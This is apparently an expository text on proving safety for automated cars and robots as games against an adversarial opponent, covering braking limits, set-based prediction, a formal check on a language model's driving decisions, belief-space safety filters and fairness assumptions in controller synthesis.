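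KeYmaera X verified all seven theorems, but none of them covers an intruder that manoeuvres both vertically and horizontally in the same encounter. In the horizontal model, the intruder can vary the closing speed only between zero and a maximum, so it cannot turn round and chase Angel. The models also track only the difference between the two climb rates, so they cannot limit either aircraft's own climb rate. In the example above, Angel is climbing at 3,400 feet per minute after 7.1 seconds at g/4, which is more than the 2,500 required by the strongest advisory and might be more than a real aircraft can achieve.

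Two of the models let Angel use an estimate of the intruder's limit that is lower than c. If he exceeds the estimate, she can revise it and choose again. This could spare her some unnecessarily hard manoeuvres, but it also lets her influence the constraints on Demon. If she set the estimate to zero, no acceleration of his would satisfy it, and the encounter would freeze. The winning strategies in the proofs do not exploit this, because they always set the estimate to c.

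### Limiting sudden pushes

A limit on acceleration cannot describe some opponents, because they can change a speed instantly. Quesel and Platzer (2012), in *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera*, studied a robot (Angel) on a factory floor (Demon) with two conveyor belts. The robot must not hit the walls, and it must leave a certain area in time because other machines may need that space. When the factory switches on a belt under the robot, the robot's speed jumps by a fixed amount.

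Each belt can push the robot only once, in a fixed direction, and only while the robot is standing on it. The limit of one push per belt is necessary because the factory also decides how long each round lasts. Without that limit, the factory could play a hundred rounds of zero length and push the robot in each one before the robot had moved.

The precondition adds that the robot must have enough room to brake. For the direction towards the far wall, the condition is

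`(c + 4·A·ε)² ≤ 2·A·L`

where c is the speed that the belt adds, A is the robot's maximum acceleration and braking, ε is the longest time between two of its decisions, and L is the distance from the belts to the wall. The left side allows for a robot that has accelerated for four full rounds and then receives a push. In the version that Quesel and Platzer verified, A is 2 and L is 7. If the robot decides at least every half second, the belt may add a speed of at most 1.29. At one decision per second, no belt speed would satisfy the condition.

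One proof shows that the robot can stay inside the walls. A second proof covers the harder goal of also leaving the area in time, but only for movement along one axis, and it still took 375,079 steps.

### Choosing the numbers

A bound based on physics keeps the guarantee robust, but physics doesn't give a convenient value for D. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (about 10 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues note that some cars on public roads probably can, because some owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyres grip well enough. Any particular limit may therefore hold most of the time but not for the car in front.

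The alternative is to choose a value that other drivers rarely exceed. IEEE takes this approach in its standard 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars should at least consider. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another, the only assumption listed is that the lead car's braking stays below a maximum, for which the overview gives a symbol but no value.

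At that time, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulations. One was a German rule that developers may assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The other was a United Nations rule for automatic lane keeping, which treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The 5 m/s² figure is a poor candidate for D because it concerns the automated car's own braking and does not limit the car in front.

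Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in their formula, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Their limit on the leader's braking describes reasonable behaviour and need not be a physical limit. In their system, a driver who exceeds it in a dangerous situation is responsible for the accident, so a proof that uses such a limit gives a blame-based guarantee.

The difference between possible and typical behaviour is even larger for pedestrians. The studies that IEEE collected include an average of 1.8 m/s for people crossing against the rules at junctions, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for the same group, and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about that of a world-class sprinter. Someone 10 metres from a car's path would reach it in 5.6 seconds at 1.8 m/s and in 0.8 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car designed to allow for the maximum running speed from every pedestrian could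 hardly move in a city.

Measurements can help choose a value in between. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the method of IEEE 2846 to derive limits on other road users' motion from recorded data, and IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on finding and validating such values. But a longer recording would probably contain harder braking, so the hardest braking recorded is not an upper limit. Ordinary traffic also includes few emergency stops, the events that matter most here. It is therefore better to estimate how often drivers exceed a proposed limit. If one hard stop in a thousand exceeds D, and a car follows a leader through a hundred hard stops a year, the assumption will fail about once in ten years for that car and almost three times a day across a fleet of ten thousand such cars.

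The distance formula shows how much longer the gap must be to lower the failure rate. At 30 m/s, a braking limit of 10 m/s² shortens the gap by 45 metres compared with no limit. Lowering the limit to 8 m/s² shortens it by only another 11 metres, although many more cars can exceed that limit. A limit close to what ordinary brakes can do thus gives most of the reduction at a small risk. It seems sensible to start there and to tighten the limit only if the gap is still too long to be practical.

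Assuming the same braking limits in all conditions can also require gaps that would be unacceptable on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more and the leader at no more than 1 g, the follower needs a gap of 41 metres. If the follower may be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A single limit that allows for ice would therefore require 695 metres on dry roads too.

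Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own limits and its own proof. They keep probabilities out of the distance formula so that each proof gives a guarantee rather than a probability. The uncertainty is instead in whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in. The risk remains, but engineers can study the sensors and weather data used to identify the region separately from the braking calculation.

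### What happens when the opponent exceeds the limit

Suppose engineers choose D = 8 m/s² and the leader brakes at 9 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The leader has then failed the opponent test, so the theorem doesn't cover the rest of that drive, however brief or slight the violation.

The physical effect is much more gradual. The leader stops about 37 centimetres earlier than the follower had allowed for if he goes back to braking at 8 m/s² after the tenth of a second, and 6 metres earlier if he continues at 9 m/s². In the second case, a follower who starts with exactly the minimum gap of 39 metres, accelerates during her response time and then brakes at only 6 m/s² will hit his stationary car at almost 9 m/s, or 31 km/h.

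The guarantee can resume after a brief lapse, because the theorem holds for every starting state that satisfies its precondition. Once the leader is back within the limit, one can treat the current positions and speeds as the start of a new game, and the guarantee applies again if the gap is still large enough for those speeds. A follower who keeps one metre more than the minimum can therefore tolerate the lapse of a tenth of a second. To rely on this, her car has to monitor the leader's braking or at least check that the gap is still sufficient.

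A small reserve will not help in every case. Koopman and colleagues mention a leader who hits a boulder that has just fallen on the road. The leader stops almost instantly without breaking any rule, and a follower at 30 m/s would have needed the full 95 metres.

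## Excluding moves that traffic rules or observed behaviour make unlikely

Limits on speed and acceleration leave Demon many moves that real drivers hardly ever make. On a country road, an oncoming car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² can move 2 metres across in one second, which is often enough to hit Angel head-on. If she has to guard against that swerve, she loses on almost every two-way road. Physical limits can't rule it out, because any car that can turn a corner can also cross the centre line. The proof has to assume something about how people drive, based on traffic law or on what Angel has observed.

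### Set-based prediction

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, aim for legal safety, which means that an automated car never causes an accident as long as other road users behave acceptably, as defined by a specification based on traffic rules. Most prediction software computes a few likely paths or a probability distribution for each vehicle, but theirs computes every place the vehicle could be. Althoff and Magdici justify this approach in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* on the grounds that a planner can use probabilities to estimate how likely a collision is, but not to prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions.

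Angel's computer repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

1. Take the other vehicle's measured position and speed, allow for measurement errors, and compute every place it could physically occupy during each coming time interval.
2. Remove the places it could reach only by breaking a rule, for example by leaving the road, overtaking where a sign forbids it, or reversing.
3. Check that Angel's planned path stays clear of everything that remains.
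4. Check the same for a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that she could start after the first part of that path.

In the car game, step 2 would add another opponent test or another condition after the & sign. The condition w ≥ 0, which keeps the leader from reversing, is already a rule of this kind.

The exact set of places a vehicle can reach is usually too hard to compute, so the software computes a larger set that contains it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) combines two such sets. One contains every place the vehicle can reach without reversing or exceeding an acceleration limit. The other contains the stretch of lane it can cover at a realistic top speed, such as 110% of the speed limit. A vehicle that keeps to both assumptions is always in both sets, so Angel only has to avoid the overlap.

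Forgetting a rule does no harm here, because Demon keeps a move that he should have lost and Angel guards against more than she needs to. Koschi and Althoff also let engineers turn off individual rules that local drivers often ignore. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, in reply to the objection that nobody can restrict what other drivers do. This is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee blame-based.

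Removing the forbidden places is not straightforward. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) predicts one second of motion for a car that travels at 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² both lengthwise and sideways. The road extends 2 metres to the car's right and 6 metres to its left. From a no-passing sign 22 metres ahead, the car must not be 2 metres or more to the left of its starting position. The naive method deletes only the places that are off the road or in the forbidden lane beyond the sign.

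If the driver steers left as hard as possible, after 0.7 seconds the car is 21 metres ahead and 2.2 metres to the left. It has not reached the sign, so the naive method keeps this position. But the car is moving left at more than 6 m/s and will pass the sign about a thirtieth of a second later, much too soon for the driver to steer back. Kochdumper and Bak's algorithm records which starting states and driver inputs lead to which positions, so it can delete every motion that breaks a rule later on. The remaining set is smaller but still contains all lawful behaviour.

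The smaller set also rests on a slightly stronger assumption. A driver who hits Angel just before the sign has not yet broken the rule, but the algorithm has deleted his motion because he was about to break it. An ordinary opponent test would not exclude him, because in the car game Demon could end the play at the moment of the collision, before failing the test.

### Fail-safe manoeuvres

A prediction covers only a few seconds, and a path that is clear for that long can still lead to a state where a collision is unavoidable, so Angel needs the manoeuvre in step 4. As Orzechowski and colleagues describe the method, she starts in a safe state with a fail-safe manoeuvre she has already verified. In each planning cycle, she looks for a path whose first part ends where another verified manoeuvre can begin. If she finds one, she drives that first part. Otherwise she carries out the manoeuvre from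 the previous cycle. By induction, she always has a verified manoeuvre available, even if her ordinary planner is bad. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) therefore adds the check to existing planners as a safety layer.

The manoeuvre must end in a state that stays safe forever. Stopping in the lane meets this condition only because traffic rules require drivers behind to stop in time. For a similar reason, Orzechowski and colleagues ignore hidden vehicles behind Angel in her own lane.

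Wherever a vehicle with right of way could emerge from outside Angel's view, Orzechowski and colleagues place an imaginary one and allow it any speed up to the assumed maximum. Suppose she can see 40 metres at a junction with a limit of 50 km/h. At the assumed maximum of 110% of the limit, the imaginary car arrives after 2.6 seconds. The proof does not cover a real car travelling at 70 km/h, which would arrive after 2.1 seconds.

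*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses earlier observations to reduce the number of imaginary vehicles. If a car could only be behind the hedge now by having crossed a visible stretch of road a second ago, and Angel saw nothing there, the method discards that car. It then searches for the most dangerous motion among the vehicles that remain. This exclusion needs weaker assumptions than one based on traffic rules, because it relies on Angel's sensors, a map and limits on how vehicles move, and much less on drivers obeying the rules.

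When a vehicle visibly breaks a traffic rule, CommonRoad's set-based prediction tool, *SPOT*, stops assuming that this vehicle will obey the rules but still assumes that all the others will. For example, if an oncoming car crosses the centre line, SPOT adds Angel's lane to the set of places that car might occupy, which leaves her less room to drive in.

This protection may come too late, because Angel verified her fail-safe manoeuvre on the assumption that the oncoming car would keep to its lane. The enlarged set may now cover the place where she planned to stop, which would leave her without a verified manoeuvre. Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that a collision might be inevitable if others behave differently than predicted, but they report that their prediction method handled rule violations in their experiments.

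### Checking a language model's driving decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses set-based prediction to check a language model's decisions. The system describes the traffic in words to a model such as GPT-4o, which ranks three pairs of actions, for example "decelerate" with "follow lane". SANDRA translates each pair into a logical formula and computes the states Angel can reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the other vehicles' predicted positions. A pair passes if Angel has at least one reachable state at every time step. Angel carries out the first pair that passes, or a fail-safe manoeuvre if none does.

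In one example, a car approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first two suggestions, accelerating into the right-hand lane and moving there at constant speed, fail because they lead to collisions. Its third suggestion, slowing down in the current lane, passes. But it fails when SANDRA also requires Angel to obey three traffic rules (keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, do not speed). The car is going too fast to satisfy the distance rule without braking abruptly, so Angel carries out a fail-safe stop.

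Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system that also relies on a language model but has no formal check. The table gives the results for 30 simulated 6-second runs in dense traffic on a four-lane highway. "Most likely" means that SANDRA checked Angel's actions against only one predicted path per vehicle.

| System | Prediction of other cars | Traffic rules for Angel | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time steps with fail-safe braking |
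|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | – | not checked | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| SANDRA | most likely | not checked | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SANDRA | most likely | checked | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA | set-based | not checked | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA | set-based | checked | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

When Angel did not have to follow traffic rules, planning for every acceptable move by the other cars, instead of only their most likely paths, eliminated the collisions and shortened the distance travelled by only 5%. The loss was below 1% in lighter traffic and 12% on a five-lane highway, so this protection need not make driving overly cautious. Requiring Angel to follow traffic rules shortened the distance much more, but she began most runs too close to the car ahead and spent the first few steps braking to correct that.

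The perfect scores are weak evidence of safety against a hostile Demon, because the other cars in the simulator followed an ordinary model of driver behaviour and were not trying to hit Angel. Protection against the worst case has to come from the proof. SANDRA overestimates where Demon can go, which is cautious, but it also overestimates where Angel can go. If the set of places it calculates she can reach is empty, the action is certainly unsafe, but otherwise a planner still has to find an actual path inside that set.

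The check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for a decision that used GPT-4o. Checking all 12 possible pairs without a language model took longer than checking three, but was still faster than waiting for the model to answer.

### Drivers who break the law

One can also allow for lawbreaking from the start, instead of waiting for a violation. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) gives each driver a ranking of properties such as safety, lawfulness and not getting stuck. The driver chooses an available action that satisfies the highest-ranked properties possible. A profile specifies which rankings a car assumes others have and which ranking it promises to follow.

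Their basic profile ranks safety above lawfulness for everyone. The car assumes that:

- other drivers will not make a collision inevitable;
- they will often obey traffic law, but not always.

In return, it guarantees that:

- it will not make a collision inevitable either;
- it will obey the law unless that leads to an inevitable collision;
- it may break the law to get out of a deadlock, if it can do so safely.

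The assumptions therefore allow for a driver who runs a red light while others still have time to brake, whereas set-based prediction with a traffic-light rule would exclude him.

Assuming that Demon will not make a collision inevitable is a vaguer restriction than a rule against crossing the centre line, because Angel cannot infer from it where the other car will not be. Two drivers can also both obey this restriction and still collide. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, debris blocks one driver's lane, and he can wait or illegally pass on the other side of the road. An oncoming driver can keep her speed or accelerate. Passing is safe if she keeps her speed, and accelerating is safe if he waits, so neither choice alone makes a crash inevitable. If he passes and she accelerates, they crash. Knowing each other's rankings does not help, because the game has two equilibria: he passes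 and she keeps her speed, or he waits and she accelerates. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest communication or a common convention.

Another of their examples involves two cars approaching a yellow light. The first car's system wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red and expects both cars to slow down. The second car's system correctly predicts that both have time to cross and expects both to continue. The first car stops, the second drives on, and they collide, although each has chosen the best action by its own ranking. An assumption about priorities therefore also needs an assumption about what the other driver knows.

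### The worst case as an equation

Observation can restrict Demon where the law does not. To see how, it helps to write the worst case as an equation. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses this form of the Isaacs equation, which applies when the players move in discrete time steps:

```
V(x) = min{ g(x),  max   min   V(f(x, u, o)) }
                   u∈U   o∈O
```

Here x is the current state and g(x) is the safety margin, which is negative after a collision. Angel chooses an action u from her set U, Demon answers with o from his set O, and f gives the next state. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs if both play optimally. It equals the current margin or the value of the next state, whichever is smaller. Angel chooses u to maximise the value of the next state, and Demon chooses o to minimise it. Angel's winning region is the set of states with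 V(x) ≥ 0.

Since V appears on both sides of the equation, one can start with V = g and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. In the earlier chase, the agent gains at least 0.1 metres on the robot every round, so each pass lowers the value by 0.1 metres while the two are far apart. After about 300 passes, the value is negative even if they start 30 metres apart.

While the car is driving, a safety filter lets the ordinary planner control it as long as V stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to Angel's best defence. Hanyang Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), who use the continuous-time version of the equation in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, warn that such a filter can interfere with a planner that is heading for a goal. The robot may get stuck or move back and forth because the filter rejects steps it needs to reach the goal.

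All the repairs so far replace O with a smaller set. A traffic rule removes the same moves from every driver, but data can show what drivers usually do in a particular kind of situation.

### Learning from driving data

*FloCOS* (2026) learns to predict, from each vehicle's recent motion, compact areas that the vehicle may occupy. If the areas contain the vehicle at every prediction step and Angel stays outside them, the two cannot collide at those steps. Whether the areas contain the vehicle must be tested empirically, so *FloCOS* measures coverage separately from the size of the areas and how well Angel drives with them.

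*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for learning how drivers divide the work of avoiding a collision. The method limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Suppose two drivers must together add 2 units to the margin's rate of change, by braking or steering, to respect this limit. An even split requires 1 unit from each. If the follower bears more responsibility, she might supply 1.5 units and the leader 0.5. A worst-case rule requires the follower to supply all 2 units and to make up for anything the leader might do to reduce the margin.

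The shares may vary with the situation, but they must always add up to at least the required total. If every driver contributes their share, the margin never becomes negative. Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the shares from recorded traffic in Boston. The network assigned more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and made a car waiting at a junction responsible for not obstructing one already crossing.

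They then simulated 120 traffic scenes of 10 seconds each. Angel's planner deliberately accelerated too much, so that the filter had something to correct.

| Assumption about other drivers | Recorded human driving that violates the rule | Safety violations in simulation | Time off the road | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | 44.0% | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| even split | 8.1% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
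| learned shares | 9.5% | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

Human drivers broke the worst-case rule in 44% of the validation data (first column of figures), so the rule is unrealistic. With the learned shares, Angel drove almost as far as with the even split and had as few safety violations as with the worst-case rule. However, the safety advantage over the even split is a difference of only two scenes out of 120, with violations in one scene (0.83%) rather than three (2.50%). The guarantee also requires other drivers to keep to their shares, and the driver in front may not behave like the average drivers from whom the shares were learned.

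### Learning about the driver in front

A belief-space safety filter, an idea that also dates from 2023, narrows Demon's options according to how this particular opponent behaves. Hu's example is a person crossing the road in front of a car. Angel does not know whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, and she considers nine possible destinations. For each hypothesis θ, she has a set O_θ of possible velocities and a belief b(θ), the probability she assigns to it. The equation becomes:

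```
V(z) = min{ g(x),  max    min     V(F(z, u, o)) }
                   u∈U   o∈Ô(z)

Ô(z) = union of all O_θ with b(θ) ≥ ε_θ
```

The state z now consists of the physical state x and Angel's beliefs b, and F updates both. Demon may choose only from Ô(z), which contains the moves of every hypothesis that Angel still takes seriously. For the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider, the threshold ε_θ is 0.2. Along the second axis of the road, the sets are:

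| Hypotheses still in play | Possible velocities |
|---|---|
| both | −8 to 2 m/s |
| pedestrian only | −2 to 2 m/s |
| Segway rider only | −8 to 0 m/s |

Suppose the person is 6 metres from Angel's path, the negative direction leads towards it, and she needs 2 seconds to get past. A Segway rider could be in her way after 0.75 seconds, but a pedestrian would need 3. She has to give way until her belief that the person is on a Segway falls below 0.2. Because the beliefs are part of the state, the calculation accounts for the fact that she will soon know more, whereas a filter that uses only the physical state has to treat her present uncertainty as permanent.

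A clever opponent can exploit this by standing still before he moves. Angel updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the likelihood of the observed velocity under that hypothesis and then rescaling. Hu models the likelihoods as bell curves centred on the middle of each set, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and −4 m/s for the rider. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 4 m/s and Angel starts with equal beliefs. Each time she sees the person standing still, the odds of "pedestrian" rise by a factor of 1.65. After three observations, her belief in the Segway is 0.18 and she drops that hypothesis. If the person is a rider and now sets off at 8 m/s, he makes a move that she had excluded. One more observation restores the belief to about 0.5, but she may already be in his path.

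The theoretical guarantee therefore holds only if Demon's actual move is always in Ô(z). Hu tested the filter against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, which learned to deceive Angel by moving so that her beliefs stayed close to even and she could not tell in time what kind of opponent she faced. In 1,000 simulated encounters, the car with the belief-space filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter based only on the physical state, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

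The more cautious filter was also less safe, perhaps because it was only approximate. An exact worst-case filter would protect every car that starts in its winning region. But the full problem has 18 dimensions, and exact calculation on a grid is impractical beyond about seven, so both filters use neural networks to approximate V. The cautious filter's winning region may also be so small that many encounters begin outside it, where the filter does not guarantee safety.

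### Certifying the filter statistically

Neither the neural network nor the inference is reliable enough for a proof, so Hu certifies the filter by conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws guarantees from random samples. The procedure is:

1. Draw N random starting states from the region where V is at least some level δ.
2. Simulate each encounter for 10 seconds against the trained adversary and count the failures, k.
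3. Find a failure rate ε high enough that so few failures would have been very unlikely.

The precise condition for step 3 is

`Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β`

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of at most k failures in N runs if each fails with probability ε. With β = 0.00001, one can be 99.999% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than ε.

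Of N = 20,000 runs, 438 were unsafe, which certifies a safe rate of 97.34% with δ = 0.1. Demon made a move outside the inferred set in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%).

Raising δ makes the certified region smaller and safer, but it also excludes many starting states in which the filter would have worked well. At δ = 0.7, the certified rate was still only 98.7%. Hu instead kept δ low and trained a separate classifier to exclude states in which the inference is likely to fail. The classifier rejected 4.67% of its test states. A new sample of 20,000 states from the remaining region produced 107 failures, which gives a certified rate of 99.21%. For the same certified safety, this method excluded far fewer states than raising δ did.

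Unlike a proof that Angel has a winning strategy, Hu's certificate covers only one fixed adversary and starting states drawn at random in the same way as the sample. The controller may lose every time from some states in the certified region, and a different adversary may find a weakness that this one missed. Hu argues that less aggressive opponents should cause no more failures, which is plausible but only an empirical observation. The certificate also assumes that the filter's own actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which may be false if people react to how the car drives.

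A certified success rate of 99.21% still allows up to one failure in about 127 encounters, or almost three a year for a car that has one such encounter a day. The actual failure rate should be much lower because real pedestrians rarely try to deceive a car, but the certificate does not establish how much lower.

When the classifier rejects a starting state, the car can hand control back to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter separately certified for that state. Hu recommends falling back on a filter that ignores beliefs whenever the inference is poor. Angel then has to allow for every move Demon can physically make, but only in encounters where she cannot trust what she has learned about him.

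## Assuming that the opponent does not obstruct for ever

Taking moves away from Demon does not help when each move is harmless and only endless repetition causes trouble. Suppose a robot is waiting at a crossing without lights. A pedestrian walks across, turns round at the kerb and steps out again whenever the robot is about to set off. The robot never gets across, even though no speed limit or traffic rule forbids any of the pedestrian's moves.

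A fairness assumption excludes this pedestrian without forbidding any single step. Demon may refuse an option many times, but if it keeps coming up, he must eventually take it. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that may reasonably assume other robots will eventually clear a narrow passage if they all have distant goals to reach. At a pedestrian crossing, the assumption has to be that the whole crossing eventually clears, because if people keep arriving, each person can leave after a few seconds and the robot still waits for ever.

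### The crossing game

The crossing can be drawn as a game with six states. Angel drives the robot and Demon plays the pedestrian.

| State | Situation | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | pedestrian on the crossing, robot at the line | Angel | pause (she waits) or creeping (she edges forward) |
| pause | pedestrian at the kerb | Demon | blocked (he steps out again) or clear (he stays back) |
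| creeping | robot and pedestrian both on the crossing | Demon | crash (he walks into the robot) or clear (he steps back) |
| clear | crossing free | Angel | across |
| across | goal reached | – | – |
| crash | collision | – | – |

Demon has no move once the crossing is clear, so the game already assumes that nobody steps out in front of a robot that has set off.

From "blocked", Angel can stay safe by waiting every time. To find the states from which she can guarantee to cross, we start with a set containing only the goal, "across". We then repeatedly add each Angel state with at least one move into the set and each Demon state whose moves all lead into it. This adds only "clear", so Angel's winning region is "clear" and "across". "Pause" is left out because Demon can step out again, and "blocked" because it leads only to "pause" and "creeping".

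Now suppose that Demon's moves from "pause" and "creeping" to "clear" are live. This means that if a play visits the state infinitely often, Demon makes the live move infinitely often. For "pause", the condition is

`□◇ pause → □◇ (pause ∧ ○ clear)`

where □◇ means "again and again, for ever" and ○ means "in the next state". Banerjee and colleagues call this strong transition fairness, and they compute the winning region as

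`νY. μX. T ∪ (Q ∩ Apre(Y, X))`

T is the goal and Q contains every state except "crash". Y contains the states not yet ruled out, which at first are all six. In each pass, X grows from the goal by the two rules above and one new rule. The new rule adds a Demon state to X if a live move leads from it into X and none of its moves leaves Y. Once X stops growing, it becomes the new Y, and the next pass begins.

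| Pass | Y at the start | States added to X, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six states | across; clear; pause and creeping; blocked |
| 2 | all except crash | across; clear; pause; blocked |
| 3 | across, clear, pause, blocked | the same four |

"Creeping" drops out in the second pass because Demon can move from there to "crash", which is no longer in Y. "Pause" stays because, if Demon steps out again, the game goes to "blocked", where Angel waits, which returns the game to "pause". Demon could keep Angel from crossing only by refusing the live move for ever, which the assumption rules out, so she now wins from "blocked" and "pause" as well.

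For goals of this kind, the method needs at most on the order of n² operations on sets of states, where n is the number of states. This bound does not depend on the number of live moves, and neither do the bounds Banerjee and colleagues give for more complicated goals.

### Why fairness does not prevent collisions

Demon also had a live move in "creeping", but Angel still lost because Demon needs only one visit to cause a crash. More generally, if Demon can force a collision within finitely many moves, he can do that first and then make all his live moves as often as fairness requires. The play is then fair and contains a collision, so Angel loses even under the fairness assumption.

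The argument requires that **after every finite play, Demon can continue in a way that satisfies the assumption, whatever Angel does.** Live moves always meet this condition, since Demon can take turns among his options whenever he returns to a state. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2018) uses a closely related notion, calling an assumption ensurable if Demon can still satisfy it after any finite play that has not already broken it.

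An assumption with a deadline can prevent collisions. Suppose the robot is waiting on a tram track, a tram will arrive in 30 seconds, and the robot needs 5 seconds to cross once the pedestrian gives way. If he only has to give way eventually, he can block the robot until the tram hits it and then leave. If he has to give way within 20 seconds, the robot is off the track within 25. However, an assumption with a deadline does not meet the condition, because once he has blocked the robot for more than 20 seconds, no later move can satisfy the assumption.

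### Computing an assumption

In the crossing game, it was easy to see which moves should be live. For larger games, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe an algorithm that derives an assumption from the game itself. The assumption must be strong enough for Angel to win, but Demon must be able to keep it whatever she does, so that she cannot win by forcing him to break it. The algorithm has two steps:

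1. Find all states from which the players could achieve Angel's goal together. Forbid every move by which Demon leaves this set.
2. Put a fairness condition on all of Demon's moves and check that Angel wins. Then drop the conditions one at a time, restoring a condition only if Angel loses without it.

The crossing game shows that the computed assumption needs checking. The players can reach the goal together from every state except "crash", so the first step forbids the pedestrian from walking into the robot. Angel can then win from "blocked" by creeping forward, because the pedestrian has to step back. The second step therefore drops every fairness condition. The resulting assumption is sufficient, but it permits a robot that pushes its way through pedestrians.

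To avoid this, one can first remove Angel's moves into states where Demon can force a collision. Without "creeping", the first step forbids nothing. The second step leaves one fairness condition, on the move from "pause" to "clear", and the resulting robot waits.

Finding the moves to forbid takes polynomial time. The cost of the second step depends on the goal:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| check a given set of fair moves, if Angel must visit certain states infinitely often, or leave a certain set only finitely often | quadratic time |
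| check a given set of fair moves, for a parity goal | in NP ∩ coNP |
| find the smallest sufficient set of fair moves | NP-hard |
| find a set from which no condition can be dropped | one check per attempted removal |

A parity goal assigns a number to each state and requires the lowest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Many complicated goals can be written in this form. A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if yes and no answers both have certificates that are quick to check. Because of the NP-hardness result, the algorithm finds only a set that cannot be reduced further, although a different set might be smaller.

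To check whether a set of fair moves is sufficient, Chatterjee and colleagues replace fairness with chance. In each state with fair moves, a random draw picks one of them. If Demon also has other moves there, the draw may instead let him choose among those. In the crossing game, this is a coin toss at "pause". The pedestrian stays back on heads and steps out again on tails. The probability that the robot is still waiting after ten tosses is less than one in a thousand, and it tends to zero as the tosses continue. They prove that Angel wins the random game with probability 1 from exactly the states where she wins the original game under fairness. The coin is a device for the calculation, not an estimate of how often pedestrians give way.

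A fair Demon can still behave in ways that a random one almost surely would not. Banerjee and colleagues point out that it may follow a fixed pattern. Suppose the robot needs the pedestrian to stay back twice in a row. A pedestrian who decided by tossing a coin would do so sooner or later, but a fair one could alternate for ever between staying back and stepping out. If the game has a separate state for the second decision, with its own live move, this pattern is no longer fair and the robot gets across. The way one divides the states therefore affects the strength of the fairness assumption.

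Other methods start the repair from Demon's winning strategy, which is also the certificate that Angel cannot win. According to a survey by Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, most of them compute such a strategy, derive an assumption that excludes it, and repeat until Angel can win.

### Weakest and permissive assumptions

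There may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose the robot has to commit to one of two crossings, left or right. Assuming that the left one will eventually clear is enough, and so is assuming that the right one will. But assuming only that one or the other will clear is not enough, because the robot does not know which to choose. Chatterjee and colleagues make the same point with an example about input signals.

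They measure the strength of a set of forbidden moves by counting the moves. Brenguier objects that this can be misleading, because forbidding one move may make a whole part of the game unreachable while forbidding another changes little. He calls one assumption weaker than another if it allows every play the other allows, and more. An assumption is optimal if it is sufficient and no weaker assumption is sufficient.

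By this measure, a game can have infinitely many optimal assumptions. Brenguier also gives a counterexample to a theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues that each starting state has a unique smallest set of moves to forbid. In his example, Angel picks one of two options and Demon has to give the matching answer. Forbidding the wrong answer to either option is enough, because Angel can then pick that option. The counterexample doesn't affect the algorithm's first step, because that step looks for a set that works from every state where cooperation could succeed, and such a set has to contain both wrong answers.

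Brenguier shows that choosing an assumption is closely tied to choosing a controller. For a given strategy of Angel's, the weakest sufficient assumption excludes only the plays in which she follows that strategy and fails. The optimal ensurable assumptions correspond to undominated strategies, those for which no other strategy does at least as well against every Demon and better against some.

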